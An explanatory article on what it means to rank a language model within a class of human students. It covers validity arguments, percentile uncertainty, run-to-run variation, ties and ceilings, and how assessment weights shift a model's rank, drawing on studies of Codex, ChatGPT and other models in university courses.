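# Ranking a Language Model in a Class of Human Students as a Measure of Its Capability

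## What it means to rank a language model in a class

Ranking a language model in a class means giving it the assignments or exams of a real course, marking its answers by the course's rules, and finding where its mark would fall among the students' marks. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, often including computer code. In September 2021, computing education researchers gave Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, two exams that 71 students had already taken in an introductory Python course. Its average over the two exams ranked 17th when compared with the students' results, according to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*.

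A class rank is easy to understand because most readers have been in a class and have some idea of what its 17th-best student is like. The rank alone is far from enough to show that Codex programs about as well as the student who came 17th, though readers may easily infer this from it.

### How a placing comes about

Someone first has to decide how to give the model the course materials. The Codex researchers pasted in the exam questions word for word. Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, gave ChatGPT all 115 pieces of work from an undergraduate course in control systems, under a "minimal effort" protocol that imitates how students really use it. At Peking University, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, had ten models sit an eight-problem programming final alongside 120 students. Scripts sent the models' programs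 to the online judge, which runs each program and reports whether it works, and a model whose program failed got a limited number of chances to repair it.

The next step is to mark the answers. Codex's programs ran on the same test cases as the students' programs, with the same weight on each question and the same penalties for wrong submissions. Essays need human readers. In June 2026 the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) gave eight models the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and had two experienced teachers mark the written answers blind (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026).

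The last step is to compare the model's mark with the students' marks. In the newspaper's trial, the two best models on the science track scored 708 points, enough to put them among the top candidates in Guangdong, whose scores the province keeps hidden. Not every study reports a rank. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that ChatGPT earned 82.24 percent against a class average of 84.99. A reader cannot tell from those two numbers how many students it beat, because a few very low marks can pull the average well below the typical student's mark.

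### Reading the number

A rank is a position in an ordered list, such as 17th. A percentile rank is the percentage of the cohort (the students whose marks serve for comparison) that scored below a given mark, with ties counted as half. If 16 of the 71 students scored higher than Codex and none tied with it, the other 55 scored lower, and its percentile rank is 55/71, or about 77. If two of those 55 had instead tied with Codex, its percentile rank would be (53 + 1)/71, or about 76. When another group repeated the exercise in July 2023 with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, only three students scored higher, which gives a percentile rank of about 96.

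Both figures are norm-referenced, meaning that they compare a result with other people's results. A criterion-referenced figure compares a result with a fixed standard instead. Codex's score of 78.5 percent on the first exam is criterion-referenced. If the 71 students had done much better, Codex's rank would have dropped but its score would have stayed the same. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) uses only criterion-referenced results, with no comparison to students' marks. It finds that, based on multiple-choice questions from 50 university courses, GPT-4 would pass 68 percent of the courses if the pass mark were 60 percent and 38 percent if it were 70 percent.

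Either kind of number is meant to reflect a construct, the ability or trait that a test is designed to measure. In the Codex exams, the construct is something like "ability to write short Python programs", and the 78.5 percent is a score. Teachers and researchers care about the construct but see only the score, so they need to know when they can infer one from the other. The study of this inference is called validity.

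### Validity belongs to an interpretation

*Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018) takes its definition of validity from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main reference work of educational testing. In this definition, validity is the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. People often call a test itself valid, but here the word applies to interpretations of its scores, so one exam can have both a valid and an invalid interpretation. A timed Python exam may be good evidence that a student can write a loop and poor evidence that the same student would make a good software engineer.

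The psychologist Samuel Messick, who did much to establish this view, illustrated it with a dictated spelling test. A teacher can report from the marks alone that a child misspelled most of the words. Saying that the child cannot spell is a claim about ability, so the teacher must first rule out other explanations for the same marks, such as that the child was deaf, inattentive or unwilling.

Yan and colleagues used the Peking exam to test whether language models could help teachers judge how hard an exam is. They combined ten models' failures, repeated attempts and running times into a difficulty index for each of eight problems, and compared it with the share of students who solved the problem. Fewer students generally solved the problems with a higher index. The rank correlation was −0.905, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly reversed. As Yan and colleagues conclude,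 the models' results can help identify which problems are harder, but not forecast how many students will pass, because the models succeeded far more often than the students did on the harder problems.

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, turned the general idea into a working method, the argument-based account of validity. Whoever wants to draw a conclusion from a score writes out the steps that lead from one to the other and then looks for evidence on each step. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry the method over to benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare AI systems. They write its logic in one line:

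M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, A is the set of additional assumptions, and I is the intended inference. I does not follow from M alone. Their procedure is to define the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Broader inferences need more conditions. They also borrow Kane's image of the steps as spans of a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the inference even if the others hold.

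Marking already involves an inference. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), which applies Kane's chain of inferences to AI systems that do office and research tasks, points out that a score reflects only the properties that the marking checked. If test cases decide a program's mark, the mark is evidence that the program returns the right outputs, but not that a colleague could read it or that its author could explain it.

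Bandalos notes that there is no generally accepted definition of validity, and some researchers reject this view and treat validity as a property of the test itself. They consider a test valid if differences in the construct cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible, since one is about what measurement is and the other is about how to justify a conclusion from it. The choice between them matters less for a class ranking than it might seem, because someone who holds the causal view would still ask whether programming ability produced Codex's mark in the way it produced the students' marks, and the premises below include that question.

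AI research has been slow to adopt either view. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4 percent offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, 32.4 percent compared the models with a human baseline, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A class ranking has a human baseline, which is an advantage over most of these benchmarks.

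### Three claims from one ranking

People use a class rank like Codex's to support at least three different claims, and much of the disagreement about such studies comes from confusing these claims.

The most modest claim is that the course is vulnerable, because a student could pass its assessments with AI. Many of the researchers set out to test this. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* assumes a user who knows nothing about the subject, and *The Lazy Student's Dream* assumes one who makes as little effort as possible. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that an ordinary student with ordinary access to the model would clear the pass mark. How the rest of the class performed hardly matters, and it doesn't matter why the model succeeds. If the exam questions and their answers were in its training data (a problem known as contamination), a student who copies its output still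 passes. A little human help is also acceptable for this claim. The Codex researchers corrected trivial formatting errors in the model's output, such as a missing comma, reasoning that a student using Codex would do the same.

A stronger claim is that the model does tasks of this kind well. Contamination matters a great deal for this claim, since a model that has memorised the answers to one exam may fail the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which a benchmark score supports a conclusion about new tasks of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be a random sample of the tasks in question, and there must be enough of them. University exams seldom meet the last two conditions in full, because teachers choose questions to cover a syllabus and have time for only a few. The students' results help in interpreting the model's score because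 they show how hard the problems were. In the Peking final, ChatGPT solved all eight problems, including one that none of the 120 students solved, which is more informative than the total alone.

The strongest claim is that the model has the ability of a student at that rank, including everything people would assume such a student can do. A teacher who learns that someone came 17th of 71 in a programming course will expect that person to explain a program aloud, find a bug in a classmate's code and cope with the follow-on course, though the exam may have tested none of this. The teacher expects this because, in long experience, people who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. Extending the expectation to a language model requires all the evidence needed for the claim about the tasks, plus evidence about the students, the conditions under which they and the model were tested,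 and whether these abilities also occur together in a model.

### From a rank to an ability

The strongest claim, written out in Kane's manner, starts from the observation that the model's mark would place it k-th in a certain class. It concludes that the model is as capable in the course's subject as the k-th student. Seven premises connect the observation to the conclusion.

1. The rank is precise and informative. "17th" has to mean something narrower than "somewhere in the upper half", and the distance between 17th and 25th has to reflect a real difference in the work.
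2. The rank survives reasonable changes of weights and tasks. A teacher who counted the second exam for more, or who set a different and equally fair paper, would have put the model in about the same place.
3. The rank survives changes of marking rules and marker. Another competent person or program, applying another defensible scheme, would have agreed.
4. The cohort is a known standard. "17th of 71" conveys a level of ability only to someone who knows how able the 71 were, just as the percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the American bar exam depends on who else sat it.
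5. The model and the students worked under comparable conditions. Time, tools, notes, the number of attempts and earlier sight of the questions all count here.
6. The test measures the same ability in both. In the Peking final nine of the ten models solved a problem that defeated all but two of the 120 students. Perhaps the models were simply better programmers. Yan and colleagues also suggest that, once the right idea is there, turning it into working code costs a model less than it costs a student, who has to type, debug and keep calm against the clock.
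7. That ability carries beyond the course. Bean and colleagues give a small example of how it might not. When an exam forbids calculators, its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success there is no guide to how it handles larger numbers.

The first three premises concern the placing itself. They and the fourth would matter just as much if the newcomer were a human transfer student. The fifth and sixth introduce difficulties that are mild for a human newcomer but apply fully to a language model. The seventh depends heavily on the sixth.

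The conclusion needs all seven premises, so moderate doubts add up. If a reader is 90 percent confident in each premise and the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. In practice the doubts will overlap, and the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent depending on how they do. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone who finds every premise fairly plausible may still have no good reason to believe the conclusion.

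If a premise fails, the rank could either overstate or understate the model's capability. The model may be more capable than its rank suggests if, for example, the students had three hours and the model had three minutes, or if the marking scheme penalised correct but unusual methods. The failure removes the support for "as capable as the k-th student" without supporting any other estimate of the model's capability.

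When a premise is weak, it is often sensible to narrow the conclusion, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give ImageNet as an example. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. When another team rebuilt the collection by the same recipe, the systems did 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which system is better much more firmly than claims about how often a system will be right. The order in a class ranking may be less stable, because the systems tested on ImageNet were all image-recognition programs, and most changes that made the pictures harder for one made them harder for the rest. A change of exam that lowers the marks of 71 students by ten each may leave a language model's mark the same or lower it by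 thirty.

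## What a rank shows and what it leaves out

A raw mark of 78 percent means little unless we know how hard the test was for people. Codex's 78 percent would have been outstanding in a class that averaged 50, and close to the bottom in one where nearly everyone scored above 90. Its 17th place among 71 students rules out both. A rank also stays the same when a teacher adds ten marks to everyone's score or stretches the scale so that the best student gets 100, changes that make raw marks hard to compare.

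Premise 1 asks for more than this. It requires the rank to be precise, and a difference of several places to reflect a real difference in the work. The formula for the percentile rank already suggests a problem:

PR = 100 × (B + T/2) / N

B is the number of students who scored below the mark being ranked, T is the number who scored the same, and N is the size of the cohort. A student adds 1 to B whether they scored one mark less than Codex or forty marks less.

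### Order without distance

Murphy and Weinhardt (2018), in *Top of the Class*, studied whether a pupil's place in a primary school class affects how well the pupil does years later. For this they needed pupils with the same score but different places. They explain how such pairs arise with a diagram of two classes of eleven students that have the same mean, the same lowest score and the same highest score. One and the same score comes fifth in Class A and second in Class B. These invented marks fit that description, with a mean of 60 in both classes:

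| Place | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 86 | 80 |
| 3 | 84 | 70 |
| 4 | 82 | 66 |
| 5 | 80 | 64 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 |
| 7 | 46 | 56 |
| 8 | 42 | 52 |
| 9 | 38 | 48 |
| 10 | 32 | 44 |
| 11 | 30 | 30 |

A student with 80 marks is fifth in Class A and second in Class B. A language model that scored 81 would take the same places, giving it a percentile rank of 64 in Class A and 91 in Class B. Comparing the class averages would not explain the difference.

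The gaps between students' scores also matter within a single class. In Class A, a model could improve from 51 marks to 79 and stay sixth, because no student scored in between. Another twelve marks, to 91, would move it up to first.

Real classes differ in the same way. Murphy and Weinhardt show six English primary school classes with the same mean score (55), lowest score and highest score. Each class has a pupil at the 92nd percentile nationally. They calculate a pupil's rank in class as (n − 1)/(N − 1), where n is the pupil's place counting from the bottom and N is the class size, so the lowest pupil gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The six pupils' ranks range from 0.83 to 0.94. In a class of 27, the median size in their data, a pupil at 0.83 has four or five classmates ahead, and a pupil at 0.94 has one or two.

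Equal steps in percentile rank don't represent equal differences in marks. If marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 2.5 more marks, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 11.

### The class as a sample

Sixteen of those 71 students scored higher than Codex, and that count has no sampling error as a description of this class. Most readers, however, want the class to represent a wider group, such as introductory programming students in general. The class is then a sample, and Codex's percentile would have been somewhat different with another 71 students.

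If p is the proportion of the sample that scored lower and n is the number of students, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For Codex, p is 55/71, or 0.775, and the standard error is about 0.05. The 95 percent range, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from roughly the 68th percentile to the 87th. Halving its width would take four times as many students.

That range is for Codex's place in the whole population. Its place in another class of 71 is harder to predict, because chance affects who is in both classes. The standard error grows by a factor of √2, so with the same exam and score, the 95 percent range for the new placing is about 7th to about 27th. Both ranges assume that the students are a random sample. But they chose the course and had the same teaching, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

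The simple formula fails near the top of the class. Only three of the 71 students outscored GPT-4, and the formula gives an upper limit above 100 percent for its rank. Wilson's interval, which works better for extreme proportions, gives a range from about the 88th percentile to the 99th.

Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2017), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals of Norm Statistics*, worked out a more general standard error for percentile ranks that also handles ties. It reduces to the simple formula when nobody in the sample has exactly the mark in question. They complain that even the publishers of psychological tests seldom report such errors, and they illustrate the problem with five-year-old boys' scores on a social skills scale. The test manual treats a score below the 5th percentile, which was 59 in its sample, as a significant deficit. Oliver scored 56 and Harry 61. Judged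 by their scores alone, Oliver has a significant deficit and Harry a moderate one. Harry's category becomes uncertain when the error in each boy's own score is taken into account, and Oliver's does too when the error in the cut-off is included.

### One run is one draw

A language model's own score also contains error. The model builds its answer piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from several likely ones, so two attempts at the same exam can earn different marks. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* reports that the Codex researchers tested the model on the Rainfall problem, a classic exercise in averaging a list of values. They gave it seven wordings of the problem 50 times each and got back a diverse range of programs, with an average score close to 50 percent.

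A mark from one run is therefore only one of the marks the model might have earned. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated each test 30 times on six benchmarks and found that some variation remained even when the models always chose the most likely next piece of text instead of choosing at random. The results of different models overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse their order.

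The most direct evidence on human placings comes from Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, placed five models among the human contestants and converted each placing into an Elo rating, a number that predicts who will do better than whom. If contestant i has rating rᵢ, a model with rating r should finish in about this place:

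m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the probability that one contestant does better than the model. Zheng and colleagues observed the model's place m and solved for its rating r. They ran every model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run and 1483 in its third. By the Elo formula, a person rated 349 points above another does better about 88 percent of the time, so the same model looked like two contestants of clearly different ability. Kimi K2's ratings stayed between 1919 and 1948. The largest swing in a single contest was 1348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one very hard problem in one run and none in another.

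Other tests have given much steadier results. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) put questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects, to several models five times each. For each combination of model and prompt, the best and worst runs differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the order of the models stayed the same. The contest results probably varied more because each contest had only about seven problems, so solving one more or one fewer could change the placing greatly. The same applies to programming finals with five to eight problems.

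Repeating the exam is an obvious remedy, but it removes only part of the error. With q questions and R runs, the variance of a model's average score as an estimate of its performance on similar questions is roughly

(b + w/R)/q

where b reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next, and w how much its results vary on the same question. More runs shrink w/R and leave b untouched. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 2 to 23 percent, depending on the model. Most of the uncertainty came from having only 99 problems, and few university exams have that many.

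Running the model repeatedly also raises the question of which rank to report. Suppose a model scores 51 in half of its runs and 91 in the other half. In Class A it would come sixth half the time and first half the time, but its average mark of 71 would put it sixth. The spread of places describes this model better than either rank alone. Chance also affects the students' marks, but giving all 71 students the same exam thirty times would not measure its effect, because they would remember the exam.

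### Ties and ceilings

An exam marked in large steps gives many students the same result. Yan and colleagues include two classes in which 107 students sat a programming final of five or six problems, scored by the number solved. Only six or seven results were possible, so on average at least 15 students shared each one.

Suppose a model and 20 of the 107 students solve every problem in such an exam, so they tie for first. The model's percentile rank is 91 if ties count as half, 81 if only students with lower marks count, and 100 if tied students count in full. Murphy and Weinhardt give tied pupils the lower place, while a newspaper would be more likely to report that the model came first. A study of a coarsely marked exam therefore needs to state how it counts ties.

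Grade inflation, the drift of marks towards the top of the scale, produces more ties. *Alternatives to the Grade Point Average for Ranking Students* (Mermin, Mitchener and Thacker, 1998) models an invented college where the average grade is A−. Since A is nearly the highest grade, good and excellent students get the same grade, and about a sixth of the college can expect a perfect average. A language model with straight As there would tie with that sixth, at a percentile rank of about 92, whether its work was brilliant or just above average in every course. A single below-average grade would drop a top student to the bottom of the second tenth of the class, or lower.

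Finer marks help only if the exam also spreads out the students' scores. If 30 of 71 students score between 95 and 100, an average of five students share each whole mark in that range, and a model that loses three marks over a formatting rule can fall fifteen places. A model scoring among the weaker students in the same class might lose three marks without changing rank.

An exam has a ceiling effect when it is too easy to separate the strongest performers. GPT-4 scored 99.5 and 94.4 percent on the two exams that Codex had taken, about 19 percentage points and 13 places above Codex. A later model can gain at most three more places and about three more points on those exams, however much better it is at programming.

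A model can rank first without a perfect score, and scoring higher then does not improve its rank. In Class A, a score of 91 and a score of 100 both mean first place. In the Peking final, ChatGPT solved all eight problems and ranked ahead of all 120 students, none of whom solved all eight. If no student had solved more than six, solving seven would also have put it first. Ranks among the students cannot separate two models that both outscore the best student, but raw scores can, as long as the exam has harder questions left.

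### Six models in an informatics course

Hersh and Fultz Hollis (2024), in *Results and implications for generative AI*, give enough detail to compare percentiles with the marks they are based on. Hersh teaches an online introductory course at Oregon Health & Science University in biomedical and health informatics, the use of data and computing in medicine. The study covered 139 students: 30 graduate students, 85 in continuing education and 24 medical students. All took ten quizzes of ten multiple-choice questions, and 51 also sat an open-book final exam of 33 short-answer questions. The comparison left out class participation and the term paper, which the models did not attempt. These two components made up 40 percent of a graduate student's course mark.

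Between February and August 2024, the researchers pasted the quizzes and the exam into the ordinary web versions of six models, once each. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the results are of historical interest as a measure of AI capability.

| | Quiz average (%) | Final exam (%) | Sum (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 75th percentile | 90 | 89.5 | 179.5 |
| Students, median | 81 | 85 | 166 |
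| Students, 25th percentile | 73 | 76 | 149 |
| Gemini Pro | 85 | 91 | 176 |
| CoPilot | 88 | 85 | 173 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 88 | 173 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 91 | 172 |
| Mistral-Large | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 88 | 76 | 164 |

Hersh and Fultz Hollis conclude that the models scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and that the best one exceeded about three quarters of the students. This is fair for Gemini Pro, whose total was 3.5 points below the 75th percentile, but slightly generous to Mistral-Large and ChatGPT Plus, whose totals were just below the median. The models were much further apart on the exam alone, where ChatGPT Plus scored at the 25th percentile and Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored above the 75th.

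That wide gap in percentiles comes from a few questions. On a 33-question exam, 76 percent is 25 correct answers and 91 percent is 30. All six models answered the same 23 questions correctly and failed the same two, so their ranks differ only because of the other eight. With 51 students, the sampling error around the 75th percentile is about 12 percentile points in either direction. Each model took the exam only once, so nobody knows how many of its answers to those eight questions would change on a second attempt.

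The percentiles are most useful for the quizzes. ChatGPT Plus scored 80 percent on both the unit 4 quiz, about technical standards, and the unit 10 quiz, about miscellaneous topics. That score matched the students' 75th percentile on unit 4 but fell in the bottom quarter on unit 10, where their 25th percentile was 90. Its lowest raw mark was 70, on unit 9, but the students found that quiz so hard that 70 equaled their 75th percentile.

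Students did better on unit 10 than on any other quiz, yet all six models scored in the bottom quarter on it, and CoPilot's 50 percent matched the lowest student mark. The overall percentiles do not show this. Gemini Pro ranked just below the 75th percentile overall, but it was at the 75th percentile or higher on one quiz and at about the 25th on another.

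## How the weights and the mix of tasks change the rank

All six models in the informatics course scored in the bottom quarter on one of the ten quizzes, the one on miscellaneous topics. If that quiz had counted for half the course mark, they would probably all have placed lower. Premise 2 is that reasonable choices of this kind hardly affect the rank.

Most teachers combine homework, exams, projects and other components into a single course mark, the composite mark. With three components it is

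C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is the mark on one component and each w is the weight of that component. The weights add up to 1. Applying the same weights to the class averages gives the average composite mark, so a model's lead over the class average is

L = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where each d is the model's mark minus the class average on that component. If the teacher moves a share s of the weight from component 1 to component 2, the lead changes by s(d₂ − d₁).

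A student who is four points above average on every task stays four points above average whatever the weights are. But if a model is 10 points above average on exams and 15 below on projects, moving ten percentage points of weight from projects to exams raises its overall mark by 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 points, relative to the class average. In a class where many students have similar marks, that can move the model up many places.

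A student with the same marks as the model would have a rank that depended just as much on the weights and the mix of tasks, and many students do better on exams than on projects. The problem gets worse the more uneven the marks are across tasks.

### ChatGPT in a control systems course

Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik gave ChatGPT a University of Illinois course and reported averages for each component, which makes the course a good example here. AE 353, Aerospace Control Systems, is compulsory for third-year aerospace engineering students and teaches them to design the signals that make a system such as an aircraft behave as intended. In autumn 2024 the students did homework on a website that marks it automatically, sat two midterms and a final exam, and completed three projects. For each project they wrote a control program in Python and a technical report about it.

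Puthumanaillam and colleagues used the free version of ChatGPT and ran each question three times, with little effect on the scores. These are the results, in percent:

| | ChatGPT | Class average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38 | 91.44 | −1.06 |
| Exams | 89.72 | 84.81 | +4.91 |
| Projects | 64.34 | 80.99 | −16.65 |
| Overall | 82.24 | 84.99 | −2.75 |

The two overall marks in this table, together with the requirement that the weights add up to 100 percent, determine the three weights. Weights of 20 percent for homework, 50 for exams and 30 for projects reproduce both overall marks to the second decimal. The course website, University of Illinois' *AE 353* (2024), lists Ornik as the instructor that term. His syllabuses for autumn 2022 and spring 2026, University of Illinois' *AE 353* (2022) and University of Illinois' *AE 353* (2026), both set homework at 20 percent, midterms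 at 30, the final at 20 and projects at 30, which matches the calculated weights.

The next table shows what would have happened under other weights, calculated from the reported component averages. This calculation is not a finding of the study. Homework stays at 20 percent, and weight shifts between exams and projects.

| Homework / exams / projects | ChatGPT | Class average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
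| 20 / 80 / 0 | 89.9 | 86.1 | +3.7 |
| 20 / 70 / 10 | 87.3 | 85.8 | +1.6 |
| 20 / 50 / 30 (actual) | 82.2 | 85.0 | −2.8 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 74.6 | 83.8 | −9.2 |

If p is the weight of the projects, ChatGPT's lead is

L = 0.20 × (−1.06) + (0.80 − p) × 4.91 + p × (−16.65) = 3.72 − 21.56p

ChatGPT's mark equals the class average when projects count for about 17 percent of the total (p ≈ 0.17). Projects counted for 30 percent in this course, and ChatGPT was below the average. With a project weight below about 17 percent, the same marks would have put it above the average. From the top of the table to the bottom, the class average changes by 2.3 points and ChatGPT's mark by 15.2.

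The last row takes only its weights from a real course. Bretl, who co-wrote the study, also teaches AE 353. In his version, described in the University of Illinois' *Syllabus*, design projects make up 60 percent of the mark, with homework and exams at 20 percent each. His students do the projects in pairs and may retake each exam once, so their averages would differ from those of Ornik's students.

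ChatGPT would have passed under any weighting of the three components, because its lowest component average was 64.34 and Ornik fails only students below 60. With homework at 20 percent, it would have earned at least a B− as long as projects counted for no more than about 39 percent. The claim that a student could pass AE 353 with free ChatGPT therefore depends much less on the weights than does the claim that ChatGPT was slightly worse than the average student.

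### From the average to the rank

These calculations all concern the class mean, which doesn't determine the rank. Puthumanaillam and colleagues plotted ChatGPT's score on histograms of the students' marks, one for the whole course and one each for homework, projects and exams. Readers can use these to estimate its rank under the actual weights.

Separate histograms of the marks for each component can't show how ChatGPT would rank under different weights, because they don't show how each student did across components. Suppose ten students had lower project marks than ChatGPT. If they also had poor exam marks, ChatGPT would stay ahead of them under almost any weights. If they had excellent exam marks, many of them would overtake it as soon as exams counted for more. The histograms look the same in both cases. A researcher who has every student's mark on every component can recompute the ranking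 under a range of defensible weights and publish the range of places alongside the official one.

Such a researcher could still narrow down the model's rank without choosing any weights. If the model beat a student on every component, it ranks above that student under any weighting. In a class of 40 students, for example, the model might beat 8 on homework, exams and projects, and lose to 5 on all three. Its rank would then be between 6th and 33rd. The weights could decide its place relative to the other 27 students, who each beat it on at least one component and lost to it on another. A narrow range would be good evidence for premise 2.

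The choice of tasks within a component also matters. On the final exam, ChatGPT averaged 97.4 percent on the automatically marked questions and 86.5 on the written ones. Its overall mark would have been about 86 if all the exam questions had been like the automatically marked ones, and about 81 if they had all been like the written ones. The students would presumably also have found one kind easier, so its lead over them might have changed less than its mark. In the projects, it averaged 65.8 on the reports and 58.5 on the code. Although the paper calls these programming projects, the project average of 64.34 implies that the reports counted for about 80 percent of it.

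The final's automatically marked questions were new variants of homework problems, and most of its written questions were midterm problems with small changes. Students already had the midterm solutions. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave ChatGPT those solutions too, its performance barely improved. A final of unfamiliar problems would have been just as fair, and it might well have lowered the students' marks more than ChatGPT's.

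### Stated weight and effective weight

The weights so far have been the percentages in the syllabus, which don't determine how much each component influences the order of the class. If every student gets 90 on the homework, the homework doesn't affect the order, even if it counts for half the course mark.

Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, apply this distinction to the ratings that American states give to schools. They call each indicator's intended weight its nominal weight and its actual influence on the composite its effective weight. The effective weight depends on the spread of the marks, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a mark from the mean.

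The University of Illinois guide *Weighting & Combining Grading Components* gives an example of two exams that a teacher wants to count equally. The first has 40 questions and a standard deviation of 7.0, and the second has 80 questions and a standard deviation of 3.5. If the teacher adds the scores, the first exam has twice the influence of the second, even though it has half as many questions. Doubling the second exam's scores before adding them would correct this.

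The same effect can change a language model's rank, as in this example with invented marks. The exam and the project each count for half.

| | Exam | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 85 | 70 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 20 |
| Model's mark | 95 | 60 |
| Distance from the mean in standard deviations | +2 | −0.5 |

The model's raw composite is (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5, and the class mean is (85 + 70)/2 = 77.5. The model scored ten points above the class mean on the exam and ten below it on the project, so by this method it is exactly average.

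Relative to the spread of marks, though, the ten points are a much larger gap on the exam than on the project. If the marks follow a bell curve, a 95 on the exam beats about 98 percent of the class, while a 60 on the project still beats about 31 percent. A teacher who wants the two components to have equal influence can first standardise the marks, replacing each with its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The model's average is then (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the two components are uncorrelated, these averages have a standard deviation of √(1/2), or about 0.71, so the model is 0.75/0.71 = 1.06 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 86th percentile. In a class of 71, it would move from about 36th to about 11th, even though its marks and the 50/50 weighting in the syllabus are unchanged.

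Students who do well on exams usually do fairly well on projects too, which reduces the jump in the model's rank. With a correlation of 0.5 between the components, the model would be at about the 81st percentile instead of the 86th.

Standardising marks is not always the right choice. For example, project marks may be widely spread because some students built a working system and others built almost nothing, while exam marks differ mainly because of careless slips. Raw marks then give the project more influence for a good reason, and standardising would give the slips more influence. To decide whether to standardise, teachers have to judge what the differences in marks mean, and they can't do that from the marks alone.

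AI is now changing effective weights in real courses. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not the answers are correct (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). He thinks marking for correctness rewards students who use AI and penalises the honest ones. If nearly everyone hands in the work, nearly everyone gets full marks, and the homework hardly affects the ranking. A language model would also get full marks, but they wouldn't measure its mathematical ability.

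Homework that teachers still mark for correctness may also be losing influence on rank. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) reports that Igor Chirikov, also at Berkeley, studied the marks of more than 500,000 students at a large Texas research university between 2018 and 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work*, the share of As rose by 16 percentage points more in courses where homework had more than the median weight than in equally AI-exposed courses where it had less. If homework marks are crowding together near the top, homework separates students less than its stated weight suggests.

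### Work a model cannot hand in

ChatGPT could attempt everything in AE 353 partly because Ornik set no team assignments, Puthumanaillam told Larson (2025) in *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*. Many courses include work that a text-based model can't do. In another control course at the same university, laboratory work counts for 30 percent of the grade and class participation for 5 percent, according to the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Course Policy*. In one course at BYU, a university in Utah, small teams of students design, build and fly a radio-controlled aircraft.

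A researcher who wants to rank a model in such a course has to decide how to count the components it can't attempt. Suppose the model averages 90 on the 65 percent of the control course that it can attempt. If the researcher drops the laboratory and participation and rescales the rest, its mark is 90. If the researcher enters zeros, its mark is 58.5. Dropping the components also reorders the students, since those who were best in the laboratory lose their advantage. Hersh and Fultz Hollis reasonably dropped the term paper and participation, but their percentiles therefore describe the models' place on quizzes and an exam, not in the whole course. A researcher could also have a person carry out the laboratory work on the model's instructions, but the mark would then depend partly on that person's laboratory skill.

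The mix of tasks can change substantially within a few years, even under the same teacher. In 2023, Yusuf Pisan's introductory course on artificial intelligence at the University of Washington Bothell weighted exercises at 15 percent, projects at 45, and a midterm and a final at 20 each. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes how he removed the exams for spring 2026 and put 20 percent on in-class exercises, 40 on weekly projects and 40 on a team project. A model that scored ten points above the class average on exams and average on everything else would have finished four points above average in 2023. In 2026 it would have lost that lead because there were no exams, and it would have had no team for the team project.

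When Pisan had his students design their ideal grading policy for the course, most groups disagreed with his new mix and proposed bringing exams back. Other teachers are divided too. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 workshop of about 70 computing teachers, for which 118 had registered. Asked which response to AI they most wanted to discuss, 37 registrants chose open-ended tasks or more ambitious projects and 40 chose oral assessment or new ways of grading. Someone who ranks a model in two of these teachers' courses, both called "software engineering", could be testing it on quite different work.

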